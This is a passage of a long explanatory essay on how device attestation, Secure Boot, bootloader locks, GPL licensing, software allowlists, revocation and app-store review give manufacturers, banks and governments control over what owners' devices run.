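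Some banks' apps block only certain functions. In the Netherlands, users report that ASN Bank's app has intermittently blocked payments through Wero since mid-October 2026, although it still opens and shows their accounts. The anoni.net community, which collected the reports in *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), found no announcement from the bank by 8 November. Wero's operator plans to replace iDEAL, a common Dutch way to pay online, by the end of 2027, so these customers may soon have trouble shopping online. Users say that Wero payments still work on GrapheneOS in the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26, which would mean that the block is not inherent to Wero.

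Governments have also adopted the checks. The BMI guide tells wallet developers to require the "strong" level on Android 13 or later but only the "device" level on Android 9 to 12, where Google demands no recent security update. A 2018 phone that has gone years without a security fix could therefore pass, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone could not. Horne (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that GrapheneOS made a similar complaint about the finance app Revolut, which still supported Android 9 while some GrapheneOS users had trouble logging in. Accepting outdated phones while excluding GrapheneOS is hard to defend on security grounds, but it makes more commercial sense because far more customers have old phones than unusual operating systems.

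Age checks could extend the problem to people who never use a banking app. In July 2025, the published code for the European Commission's age-verification app, which is a model for national versions, listed Play Integrity and App Attest among its planned features.

### Accepting other keys

In its *Attestation compatibility guide*, GrapheneOS asks banks to check phones using Android's hardware attestation directly. The phone's security hardware signs a report that includes a fingerprint of the key used to verify the operating system at start-up. A bank that accepted the fingerprints of GrapheneOS's official keys, as well as manufacturers' systems, would recognise a genuine copy of GrapheneOS and could still refuse a copy that somebody had altered and signed with another key.

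Wero's operator disagrees, according to letters that customers posted, as summarised in the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026). The operator wrote that hardware attestation can show that a key was created in protected hardware and has stayed there, but not that the app and the running operating system are intact. This is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, which says the same mechanism gives a strong signal of how the phone started. The BMI guide says hardware attestation could support systems without Google's services, but does not require developers to offer this.

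Start-up evidence can become outdated, as the operator says, but a "device" verdict on a recent phone relies largely on the same evidence. The better argument for Play Integrity is that it saves banks work, because Google decides which systems are sound and keeps the list current. With direct attestation, each bank would have to judge the alternative systems itself, follow their key changes and take the blame for a bad choice.

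### What refusal is worth to a bank

A hypothetical bank has 10 million app users, of whom 0.5%, or 50,000, use unapproved systems. Each customer brings in $20 of profit a year. If the bank refuses these 50,000 and they all leave, it loses $1 million. If the refusal also prevents $2 million of fraud, the bank ends up $1 million ahead. But if losing access costs each of the 50,000 more than $20, in lost time or the price of a second phone, their combined loss is larger than the bank's gain.

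The bank might do better to accept part of the group. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 run GrapheneOS and account for only $50,000 of the fraud. Keeping them would preserve $200,000 of profit, so the bank would be $150,000 better off than if it refused everyone, before the cost of checking another set of keys. At a bank a tenth of the size, the gain would be $15,000, which might not pay for the engineer's time.

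Customers can punish a bank only if they can switch to one that doesn't use the check. If most other banks use it too, perhaps four out of five of the 50,000 will stay and put up with the website. The bank then loses $200,000 instead of $1 million, so refusing them is profitable even if it prevents far less fraud. Each bank that adopts the check lowers the cost of adopting it for the next. Attestation stays voluntary in the sense Schoen's opponents meant, but it gets steadily harder for customers to decline.

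### The attempt to bring attestation to the web

Schoen's first example of abuse was a website that turns away disfavoured browsers. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a system that could have been used this way. A website would ask the browser for a token, and an attester, such as the maker of the operating system, would sign a statement about the device and its software. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in web games.

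They recognised the risk of exclusion and considered a safeguard called a holdback. For a small share of users at each site, the browser would send no token even though the device was acceptable. With a 5% holdback, the imaginary bank would shut out 547,500 customers instead of 50,000 if it refused everyone without a token. The lost profit, about $11 million, would far exceed the $2 million saved, so the bank would have to find some other way to handle people without tokens. But bots could pose as held-back users, which would make the token less useful against them.

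Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. Google abandoned it in November 2023 in favour of a narrower system for media that Android apps show in embedded browser windows. Apple had already introduced a related feature, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. It lets a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device, and sites mainly use it to let visitors skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots. Visitors without a token usually only have to solve the puzzle.

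## Signed boot, locked bootloaders and the GPLv3

A device with verified boot, such as the iPhone, will not start software that lacks an accepted signature, whereas with attestation any refusal comes from a service. How much verified boot restricts owners depends mainly on who can change the list of accepted signers. On most PCs the owner can change it, but on many phones, televisions and games consoles only the manufacturer can.

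### Who holds the keys to a PC

A PC with Secure Boot keeps its keys and lists in the firmware. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* and Hicks, in *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*, describe the usual arrangement:

| Item | Who usually controls it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The PC's manufacturer | Approves changes to the key-exchange keys |
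| Key-exchange keys | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Approve changes to the two lists below |
| Accepted signers | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Lists certificates whose software may start |
| Refused software | Microsoft | Lists software and signers that may not start |

When the PC starts, the firmware checks whether the bootloader is on the refused list. If it isn't, the firmware looks for a signature from an accepted signer and starts the bootloader only if it finds one. The bootloader then checks the kernel in the same way.

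The developers of a Linux system could sign their bootloader with their own key, but they would have to persuade every PC manufacturer to accept it. Nearly all PCs already carry a Microsoft certificate for other companies' software, so most Linux systems start through shim, a small program that Microsoft signs. Shim contains the Linux developers' public key and uses it to check the software that loads after it. The developers can release a new kernel without asking Microsoft, but they need Microsoft's signature for each new version of shim. Microsoft, a competitor, therefore decides whether Linux starts on a PC with factory settings. It has signed shim for the main Linux systems since 2012, though it requires some business PCs to ship with the certificate for other companies' software switched off.

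Owners can change these arrangements. Shim has its own list of keys, and an owner can add one by restarting the PC and confirming the change at the keyboard, which malicious software can't do unnoticed. An owner can also replace the platform key and accept only software she has signed herself. Her PC would then be safer than with the factory settings, because it would reject even a faulty bootloader that Microsoft had signed. However, removing Microsoft's certificate can leave the screen blank, because many graphics cards contain firmware signed by Microsoft.

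Most owners who want to avoid the Secure Boot check switch it off. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues write that Secure Boot is often disabled or badly configured, either to support old software or because people find it inconvenient.

Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn off the start-up check. For tablets with Windows RT, a version for Arm processors, the same rules forbade manufacturers to let owners turn off the check or change its keys. Microsoft's Surface RT, released in October 2012, had much the same start-up check as a laptop, but its owners could not install Linux. In 2016 researchers disclosed a mistake by Microsoft that let owners get round the lock. By then Microsoft had abandoned Windows RT, and its rules for Windows 10 no longer required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn off the check.

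### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, created in 2011, expired this year. Microsoft (2026) listed three "hard deadlines": 24 June for its key-exchange key, 27 June for the certificate that covers shim, and 19 October for the one that covers the Windows bootloader.

PCs kept working after those dates because their firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a bootloader. After the last deadline, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) and Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) both reported that PCs with only the old certificates still started.

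The expiry of Secure Boot certificates affects updates. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the 2023 replacement certificates gets no new Windows bootloader, no additions to the list of refused software and no fixes for newly found faults in the start-up software. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state". Such a PC will also refuse a new version of shim that has only a 2023 signature, unless the owner switches off Secure Boot.

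Most home PCs receive the new certificates through Windows Update. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* notes that unsupported systems, including Windows 10 without extended updates, do not. Other PCs need new firmware from their manufacturer, partly because a new key-exchange key must be approved with the platform key, which Microsoft doesn't hold. The manufacturer may no longer support an older model. An owner who has installed her own platform key can approve the change herself. Owners who missed the deadlines can still install the new certificates in the usual way.

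### Unlocking an Android phone

A locked bootloader on an Android phone checks the operating system's signature and refuses to start a system that fails, while an unlocked one shows a warning and then starts any system. To unlock a phone that allows it, the owner turns on an option in the settings, connects the phone to a computer, sends a command and confirms it on the phone.

When the owner unlocks the bootloader, the phone erases all its data. Otherwise, a thief could unlock a stolen phone, install a system that skips some of the usual protections and try to get at the owner's files. The owner loses little if she has made a backup.

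Google's Pixel phones also let the owner install a different key and lock the bootloader again. GrapheneOS relies on this, so a Pixel running it will not boot altered copies of GrapheneOS, just as a new Pixel will not boot altered copies of Google's system.

Since 2013, many Samsung phones have contained an electronic fuse that blows the first time the phone starts a system Samsung hasn't approved. A blown fuse can show an employer or a second-hand buyer that somebody has tampered with the phone, but it also permanently disables Samsung's payment service and encrypted folder, even if the owner restores the original software.

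Some manufacturers have since restricted unlocking further. In July 2025 developers who examined One UI 8, Samsung's new version of Android, found that it no longer allowed bootloader unlocking. Samsung's American models had lacked the option for years, but the update also removed it from phones sold elsewhere. Samsung had not announced the change. Some commentators linked it to European cybersecurity rules for radio equipment that took effect that August, although those rules don't forbid unlocking. Xiaomi, which already made users qualify for unlocking through its user forum, cut its limit in 2025 to one phone per account per year. It has said its restrictions protect users' data.

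Security is a good reason to make unlocking slow and conspicuous, because dishonest resellers have sold phones with malicious systems installed, and a buyer may not understand the warning at start-up. Security is a weaker reason to abolish unlocking, since the process already protects the owner's files by erasing them. Abolishing it would also leave phones less secure once the manufacturer stops issuing updates, because owners couldn't switch to a system that still gets them.

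### TiVo and version 3 of the GPL

The Linux kernel, which is at the core of every Android phone, is free software. Its licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), lets anyone use, change and sell it, provided that whoever distributes it also makes the source code available. The licence dates from 1991, when people who had a program's source code could usually run a changed version on the same machine.

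TiVo's digital video recorders ran Linux, and the company published the source code. Later models checked the software for TiVo's signature and would not run modified versions, so owners could read, change and compile the code but could not run the result on their own recorders. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement and wrote the original GPL, called this practice tivoization.

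Stallman objects in the GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* that manufacturers use this lock to protect features they know customers would remove. They benefit from the freedom to change the software, then deny it to their customers. He rejects the reply that dissatisfied customers can buy another brand, saying that "a choice of masters isn't freedom". He adds that competition can't help with copy protection on DVD players, because the law forbids the sale of players without it.

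As a remedy, section 6 of the GNU Project's *GNU General Public License version 3*, published on 29 June 2007, requires a company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software to supply "Installation Information" along with the source code. This information includes any methods, procedures or keys an owner needs to install and run a modified version. The device also may not stop the program from working merely because somebody has modified it.

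Suppose a television accepts only software signed with the private key 7 from the toy RSA example. Its manufacturer could comply with the GPLv3 by giving buyers that key, but then anyone could sign software for every television of that model. A better option would be to let each owner register her own key, as PCs do.

The rule covers goods that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, and anything made for installation in a home. A product is exempt only if it has no significant consumer use, so a laptop is covered even if most buyers are businesses. Doubtful cases are also covered. An earlier draft defined "consumer product" by reference to an American warranty law, but the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, dropped the reference after readers abroad objected.

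The licence waives this duty if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software on the device, for example because the program is in permanent memory. A manufacturer that wants to send updates can't use this exception. Manufacturers don't have to provide support, a warranty or updates for modified software. Network operators may also refuse access to a modified device that harms the network's operation or breaks its communication rules.

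### Why Linux stayed on version 2

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the draft clause "insane", according to LinuxDevices' *GPLv3 to mandate device hackability?* (2006). He thought a software licence should secure access to the source code and set no terms for the hardware that runs it. Barr reports in *Torvalds versus GPLv3 DRM restrictions* that Torvalds suggested opponents of copy protection instead release films and music under licences that forbid anyone to encrypt them. Other kernel developers said in 2006 that they deeply disliked some uses of copy protection but would not accept a licence that restricted how people use software.

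When Torvalds said the kernel's position was that GPLv2 allowed what TiVo did, Cox (2006), a leading kernel developer, replied that this was the position of "Linus and some other copyright holders". He reserved the right to sue companies that did the same with his code, though he too found the new GPLv3 clause problematic.

Changing the licence would have been very difficult in any case. Torvalds had specified version 2 only, and the many people who owned parts of the kernel would have had to agree or see their code replaced. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) adds that if Linux had required manufacturers to accept modified versions, much of the industry might have moved to another kernel and stopped funding Linux. Nobody can test that, but Apple's conduct makes it plausible. For years Apple shipped an old GPLv2 version of Bash, a program for typing commands, instead of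 the newer GPLv3 releases, and in 2019 it replaced Bash as the Mac's default with a program under a different licence. Stallman's supporters can answer that Linux's success has put free code into billions of devices whose owners can't change it.

### The Vizio case

GPLv2 requires distributors to supply "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". People have long argued about whether this covers installation on a locked device, and a California court has now partly answered the question.

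The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, bought a Vizio television that ran Linux and asked for its source code. It hoped to develop a system for the set that did not track viewers for advertising. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, Vizio sent six versions of the code, and the Conservancy alleged in its complaint that none would fully compile. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a customer, whereas the plaintiffs in earlier American cases over the GPL had all owned the copyright, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026).

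On 23 December 2025 the judge ruled that GPLv2 does not oblige Vizio to let users reinstall software in a way that preserves every feature or keeps the television working properly. Vizio has to provide the code so that others can copy it, change it and use it elsewhere. In *GPLv2 affirmation…* (2025), Torvalds welcomed the ruling as confirmation of his long-held view. He also criticised Vizio for using Linux without at first releasing the source.

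The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never asked for modified televisions to keep all their functions. Corbet finds this only partly convincing, because the Conservancy wrote in its complaint of removing surveillance features and maintaining televisions that Vizio no longer supports, and both require a set that runs modified software. He suggests that the Conservancy might be satisfied with something like the developer mode on Google's Chromebook laptops, which lets owners install other software but disables some features. The judge did not decide whether GPLv2 requires that much, and Corbet doubts she would have said yes.

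Some manufacturers offer such a compromise voluntarily. A reader of Corbet's article described Wi-Fi access points from the security company Sophos, which publishes a signing key for developers. The devices reject software signed with that key until the owner connects a cable and turns on developer mode. Another reader, an engineer who has worked on potentially dangerous products, doubted that owners would repeat the manufacturer's safety analysis before changing such products. She proposed locking the part of the software that affects safety and opening the rest.

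The wider dispute over the source code continues. FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that the judge tentatively sided with the Conservancy on 4 December 2025. But in her latest ruling, in February 2026, she sent the case to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the open questions include whether a customer can enforce the licence and whether Vizio made a separate promise by offering the code in a menu on the television. The court first set the trial for January 2026 and then for August, and the Conservancy now gives the date as late 2026. Even if the Conservancy wins completely, Vizio will not have to keep a modified television fully working.

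### How long console locks last

Owners who can't get permission can try to break the lock, and games consoles have the longest record of such attempts. Manufacturers often sell consoles for little or no profit and earn their money on games, so they have good reason to invest in strong locks. Some owners want to copy games or run their own programs. In this table, a defeat means somebody publicly showed how to run software the manufacturer had not approved.

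| Console | Release | First public defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 |
| Wii | November 2006 | Early 2008 |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2024 in part, 2026 in full |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Early 2018 |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 2022 |

Five of the seven locks lasted less than two years. The other two were on consoles that let owners run their own software legitimately. Sony let owners install Linux on the first PlayStation 3 models until it withdrew the feature in April 2010, and hackers had thoroughly broken the lock by the end of that year. Microsoft has offered a developer mode on the Xbox One for a small fee since 2016. People with the skill to attack these consoles therefore had less reason to do so. But Microsoft also designed the Xbox One's processor to resist physical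 tampering, so better engineering may explain just as much of why that lock lasted.

Breaking a console's security doesn't open every unit. Manufacturers repair most faults with updates, and they can ban modified machines from online play. In 2018 hackers found a flaw in Switch code that Nintendo could not change after manufacture, so the company could correct it only in new units, and millions of vulnerable consoles were already in people's homes. Nintendo still went on to sell more than 150 million Switches and a great many games, because most owners never tried to modify their consoles.

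## Allowlists, blocklists and revocation

A games console uses an allowlist, which lets it run only the programs its manufacturer has approved. Ordinary antivirus software on a PC uses a blocklist, which stops programs that somebody has identified as harmful and lets everything else run. A program that nobody has examined yet will therefore run under a blocklist but not under an allowlist. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes a compromise in which the computer prompts the user or an administrator about each unknown program.

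### How a list identifies a program

A hash identifies a program exactly, but every update to the program changes the hash. A company that allowlists programs by hash has to add each new version promptly, or its staff can't use it. It also has to remove old versions with known flaws, or they will still be allowed to run. Hashes work even less well on a blocklist, because a malware author can change one byte and get a hash that nobody has listed.

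A rule can instead accept everything a particular developer has signed. This rule keeps working after updates, but it also accepts the developer's old, flawed versions and any malware signed with the developer's stolen key. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. An administrator can use the signature to confirm that an update is genuine and then add the update's hash to the list.

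Some systems decide whether to run a program by where it came from, and usually accept only programs from an official app store. This leaves the checking to the store, so the system runs any bad programs the store's reviewers missed and blocks good ones that developers distribute elsewhere.

Security software can also watch a running program and stop it if, say, it starts encrypting hundreds of documents, as ransomware does before demanding payment to restore them. This works even on a program nobody has seen before. But some backup programs encrypt hundreds of documents too, and by the time the security software detects ransomware, some files have already been encrypted. A program that has been harmless so far may also become harmful later, and no procedure can predict what every program will do.

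### A million new programs

Suppose developers release 1,000,000 new programs in a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. A blocklist that catches 99% of the harmful programs lets 10 through. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it never blocks a harmless program. An allowlist that includes 99% of the 999,000 harmless programs and none of the harmful ones stops all 1,000 harmful programs but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Real reviewers sometimes approve harmful programs and reject harmless ones, so the table also includes two allowlists with imperfect approval.

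| System | Harmful programs that run | Harmless programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist that catches 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Allowlist, no harmful programs approved | 0 | 9,990 |
| Allowlist, 0.5% of harmful programs approved | 5 | 9,990 |
| Allowlist, 1% of harmful programs approved | 10 | 9,990 |

The perfect allowlist stops ten more harmful programs than the blocklist, but it also blocks 9,990 more harmless ones. It is worth having if a harmful program does, on average, more than 999 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. If reviewers approve 0.5% of the harmful programs, the allowlist stops only five more, and the damage ratio has to exceed 1,998. If they approve 1%, the allowlist stops no more harmful programs than the blocklist.

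For a power station, the ratio may well be high enough. One harmful program could shut the plant down, and its control computers need so few programs that operators would miss hardly any of the 9,990. A student who likes trying small programs from the internet would miss far more of them, and a harmful program would do much less damage.

When a harmful program gets through, it hurts users, who will probably complain to whoever runs the list. Blocking a harmless program costs its developer sales, but most users never find out what they missed. The list's operator therefore hears far more about harmful programs it let through than about harmless ones it blocked, which gives the operator a reason to be slow with approvals.

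Most of the harm from wrongful blocking falls on small developers. Reviewers with limited time naturally start with the most widely used programs. Fees also weigh more on small developers. Apple charges $99 a year for the membership a developer needs to get Mac programs approved. That is about a hundredth of a cent per customer for a company with a million customers and about $2 per customer for a hobbyist with fifty. Some systems also rely on a program's reputation. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter, for example, warns Windows users about files that few people have downloaded, which discourages further downloads.

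### Allowlists in use

Sedgewick and colleagues judged allowlists significantly better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware. They strongly recommended allowlists for high-risk computers and found them most practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day, such as a kiosk that runs only a web browser. They advised testing a list first in audit mode, which records the programs it would have blocked but lets them run. Organisations also need dedicated staff to maintain the list. They considered allowlists generally not feasible for home and small-office computers, which usually have no central management.

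Windows has a built-in tool of this kind, App Control for Business. An administrator writes rules based on hashes, signers or file locations, tries them in audit mode and then enforces them.

Microsoft and Apple have since brought allowlists to home users by managing the lists themselves. Some laptops come with Windows in S mode, which runs only apps from Microsoft's store. The owner can leave S mode free of charge but cannot go back. Apple's system, notarization, covers Mac programs that developers distribute outside its store. The developer uploads the program, Apple scans it automatically for malware, and the Mac checks for Apple's approval when the user first opens the program. The owner can allow a program without that approval in the settings.

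In August 2020, Apple's scan approved malware disguised as an installer for Adobe's Flash Player. Apple withdrew the approval after researchers reported it, but the attackers had new versions approved within days.

North Korea has gone much further with Red Star OS, its version of Linux for PCs. The German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess presented an analysis of the system in 2015. If a user altered certain core files, the computer restarted. The system also added a hidden mark, based on the serial number of the computer's disk, to documents and videos on USB sticks, so that the authorities could trace who had passed them on. Its "virus scanner" could delete any file that matched a blocklist of patterns, which the user could not control.

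A year later the same researchers described a North Korean tablet, Woolim, that applied an allowlist to files as well as programs. The tablet opened a document or video only if the government had signed the file or the tablet itself had created it. People could therefore take photographs but not show them on a friend's tablet. No allowlist sold elsewhere does anything comparable, but consoles and phones use the same signature check.

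### When an approved program proves bad

An approval lasts until somebody withdraws it. If an approved program turns out to have a serious flaw, attackers can copy it onto machines that never had it, and those machines will run it. The list's operator could stop accepting the developer's signature, but that would also block the developer's sound programs. Operators therefore tend to list the bad files as exceptions, which adds a blocklist to the allowlist. A bad file still runs on each machine until somebody finds it and the exception reaches that machine.

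Under Secure Boot, Microsoft's signature covers a great deal of software from many companies. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a design document for shim, the small Microsoft-signed program that starts Linux, notes that even Microsoft's narrower certificates each cover about a year's worth of signed files. Revoking a certificate would disable too much software, so for years Microsoft mostly blocked bad files individually by listing their hashes.

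In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux systems use. Many suppliers had signed their own copies of GRUB, often in several versions, so blocking them meant adding 150 hashes and three certificates to the blocklist in PC firmware. These additions took up about 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available for the list. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, which left room for only one more event of that size. According to Debian, the work took each supplier many person-months, and its developers expected the last machines to take years to update.

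Shim's developers and Microsoft responded with generation numbers. Each copy of GRUB now carries a number inside the signed file, and shim refuses any copy whose number is below a stored minimum. Suppose the minimum is 3 when somebody finds a new flaw. Every supplier releases a repaired version numbered 4, and an update raises the minimum to 4. This blocks every supplier's older numbered versions without making the list longer. If one supplier gets its repair wrong, a separate number for its product can rise from 1 to 2, and the other suppliers don't have to release anything.

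Generation numbers save space, but a mistake in applying them can still stop a computer from starting. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimum generation number on PCs to block old versions of shim. Microsoft had meant to skip PCs that also ran Linux, but the update failed to recognise some of them, and Linux would no longer start on those machines. Microsoft left the change out of the September update.

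Software older than the numbering system also ignores the numbers. In February 2026 the security company ESET reported 11 such versions of shim, all signed by Microsoft. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that attackers could bring one of these to almost any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, whatever operating system it ran. One came from the software that Finland uses for its school-leaving examinations. Microsoft blocked all 11 by hash on 9 June 2026. Their certificate expired later that month, but its expiry would not have blocked them.

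### The revocation that Microsoft has not enforced

The BlackLotus malware, which used a genuine but flawed Windows bootloader to get past Secure Boot, led to an even longer delay. Microsoft released a fix in May 2023 but left it switched off. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains why. A PC that blocks the old bootloaders also cannot start from recovery drives or installation disks that contain them. Some HP computers needed new firmware before they could accept the change, and some virtual machines would not start after it. Owners cannot undo the change while Secure Boot is on, even by erasing the disk.

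Microsoft warns that when a company starts its computers over the network, the server can't switch to the new bootloader until every machine it serves will accept it. One outdated PC can therefore delay the change for the rest.

Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable bootloaders individually, but in April 2024 it prepared to refuse the entire 2011 certificate that had signed them. It has promised at least six months' notice before making this compulsory, and by August 2026 it had not announced a date. *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate* (Tittel, 2026) describes requesting the change by hand on a single laptop that November. In March 2026 a Microsoft employee told an administrator that blocking the 2011 certificates at that point "would completely break Windows", but added the next day that Microsoft did recommend blocking the bootloader's certificate in the long run.

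The delay is defensible because an update that disables even one PC in a thousand would disable many PCs, and BlackLotus needs administrator rights or physical access. But it means that more than three and a half years after the first fix, PCs whose owners have done nothing may still accept a bootloader that Microsoft knows is unsafe. The replacement certificate should at least make the final step easier. Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) reports that Microsoft stopped signing anything with the old certificate on 19 October, so no new software will depend on it.

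Future PCs may have more space for such lists. Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that a planned version of Secure Boot designed to resist quantum computers calls for 256 KB of firmware storage, though its larger keys and signatures will use some of it.

### Malware with Microsoft's signature

BlackLotus exploited a flaw in a legitimate program, but criminals have also obtained signatures for malicious programs they wrote themselves. These are usually drivers, which let Windows control hardware. Drivers run in the kernel, so a malicious one can shut down the antivirus software. For this reason, Windows generally requires Microsoft's signature on new drivers.

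Security companies told Microsoft in February 2023 that they had found 133 malicious drivers. Microsoft had certified most of them, according to gHacks' *Malware found in over 100 signed Windows drivers*. The oldest dated from April 2021, more than two years before Microsoft blocked the drivers in July 2023. Microsoft (2023) found that the attackers had used several accounts in its programme for hardware developers, and that nobody had broken into Microsoft's own accounts. It then suspended the developer accounts.

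Microsoft has certified far more than 133 drivers, so its error rate may be low, but even a low rate gives limited protection because criminals can use one approved driver against any number of victims. Criminals have also kept getting signatures. In May 2026 Microsoft shut down a criminal service that had used the company's own signing platform to create more than 1,000 fraudulent certificates, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Disrupts Malware Signing Service Used By Ransomware Groups*. Two months later, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Ransomware Exploits Malicious Driver to Remove Cybersecurity Protections* described an attack that again used malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature.

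Even revocation doesn't always work. In February 2026 intruders used an old driver from a maker of forensic software to shut down security programs. The driver's certificate had expired in 2010 and the issuer had revoked it, but splintersfury's *EnPortv.sys* explains that Windows still loaded the driver under an exception for old signatures.

### Isolation

A computer can also let any program run but isolate it from the rest of the system. Nearly every website, for example, sends the browser a program, which the browser runs without anyone's approval. The program can change its own page, but it can't read the user's files or a bank page open in another tab. Phones confine each app in a similar way, and Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system for PCs, runs different tasks in separate virtual machines.

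With perfect isolation, all 1,000,000 programs in the example could run, and the 1,000 harmful ones could damage only the data their users gave them. Small developers wouldn't have to wait for approval. In practice, the software that isolates programs has flaws, and attackers sometimes find them. Many useful programs also need access to files or other resources outside their isolated area. A backup program, for example, has to read all the user's files, so the system asks the user for permission. A harmful program can request the same permission under a pretext.

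Isolation also does little when the computation itself is the harm. From 2017, many web pages secretly used visitors' processors to mine cryptocurrency without leaving the browser's sandbox. Limiting processor time can reduce this abuse, but it also slows games and video editing.

Such limits don't help when the computer's owner wants the harmful result. Suppose someone runs a program that guesses passwords until their hashes match those in a stolen file. The program needs only the file and the processor, so it can run in complete isolation. That isolation protects the rest of the owner's computer, but not the people whose password hashes were stolen. To protect them, somebody would have to stop the owner from running the program, which again requires an allowlist or a blocklist on a machine the owner controls.

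## App stores and developer registration

A phone's app store is the closest thing to an allowlist that most people use. Apple has reviewed every app in its store since 2008, and until 2024 ordinary iPhone owners had no other official source of apps. Android phones also accept apps from outside Google's store, but in September 2026 Google began requiring developers to register with it even if they distribute their apps through another company's store.

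### From a developer account to an iPhone

Suppose Ada, the developer in the toy signature example, wants to sell a puzzle game for the iPhone. She joins Apple's developer programme, proves her identity and accepts Apple's contract. Apple issues a certificate for her public key. She signs the game with her private key and uploads it. Apple's automated tools and human reviewers then check it against the company's guidelines.

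If Apple's reviewers approve the game, Apple adds its own signature, and customers' iPhones will run it. Ada, the game's developer, can put it on her own iPhone without review, but with a free account it stops working after seven days and she has to reinstall it.

Apple usually takes 30% of the price of apps and digital goods, or 15% from developers who earn up to $1 million a year. It takes nothing from sales of physical goods.

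Apple can remove an app from its store, which stops new downloads but leaves installed copies working. Revoking a certificate can also disable installed apps. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate meant for Facebook's staff apps after Facebook used it to give the public an app that tracked its users. Facebook's own internal apps then stopped working on its employees' iPhones.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) show how often the company used these powers:

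| Point of control | Apple's power | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Refuse an account | More than 138,000 refusals |
| Review | Reject an app or update | 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions |
| Sale | Take a commission | Usually 30% or 15% |
| Store listing | Remove an app | 166,899 apps |
| Developer account | Close it | 193,035 accounts |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions, though a developer may submit the same app several times. Nearly two thirds of the rejected submissions broke performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps. About 7% broke safety guidelines, but that figure understates the protection users get, because Apple classifies privacy separately and rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations.

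Apple removed 82,509 apps from the App Store in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025), and twice as many in 2025. More than half of the 2025 removals were for fraud, and most of the rest came from a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423, or 1.6%. Apple says this is because most of the apps were fraudulent or illegal, which may well be true, but Apple judges the appeals itself.

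App review also misses many fraudulent apps. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something like a calculator or a puzzle and then became fraudulent. The $2.2 billion in Apple's headline mostly concerns stolen cards and other payment fraud, which Apple could fight in its own store even if iPhones accepted apps from anywhere.

### Governments at the same gate

A government that wants an app off every iPhone in its country only has to persuade one company, Apple. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand, each only from the App Store of the country that demanded it. Apple says it does this because apps must follow the law wherever they operate.

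Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's request in 2025. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) puts the earlier figures at seven in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024. Apple doesn't name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were VPNs, which people use to reach blocked sites. Demand for VPNs had surged as Russia blocked YouTube, WhatsApp and other services. Apple removed 196 apps at China's request in 2025, down from 1,307 in 2024, perhaps only because the authorities had fewer apps left to remove.

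Apple's report lists 39 app removals in the United States. All were apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Apple withdrew them under an act of Congress and restored them in February 2025. The count does not include ICEBlock, the best-known American removal of the year.

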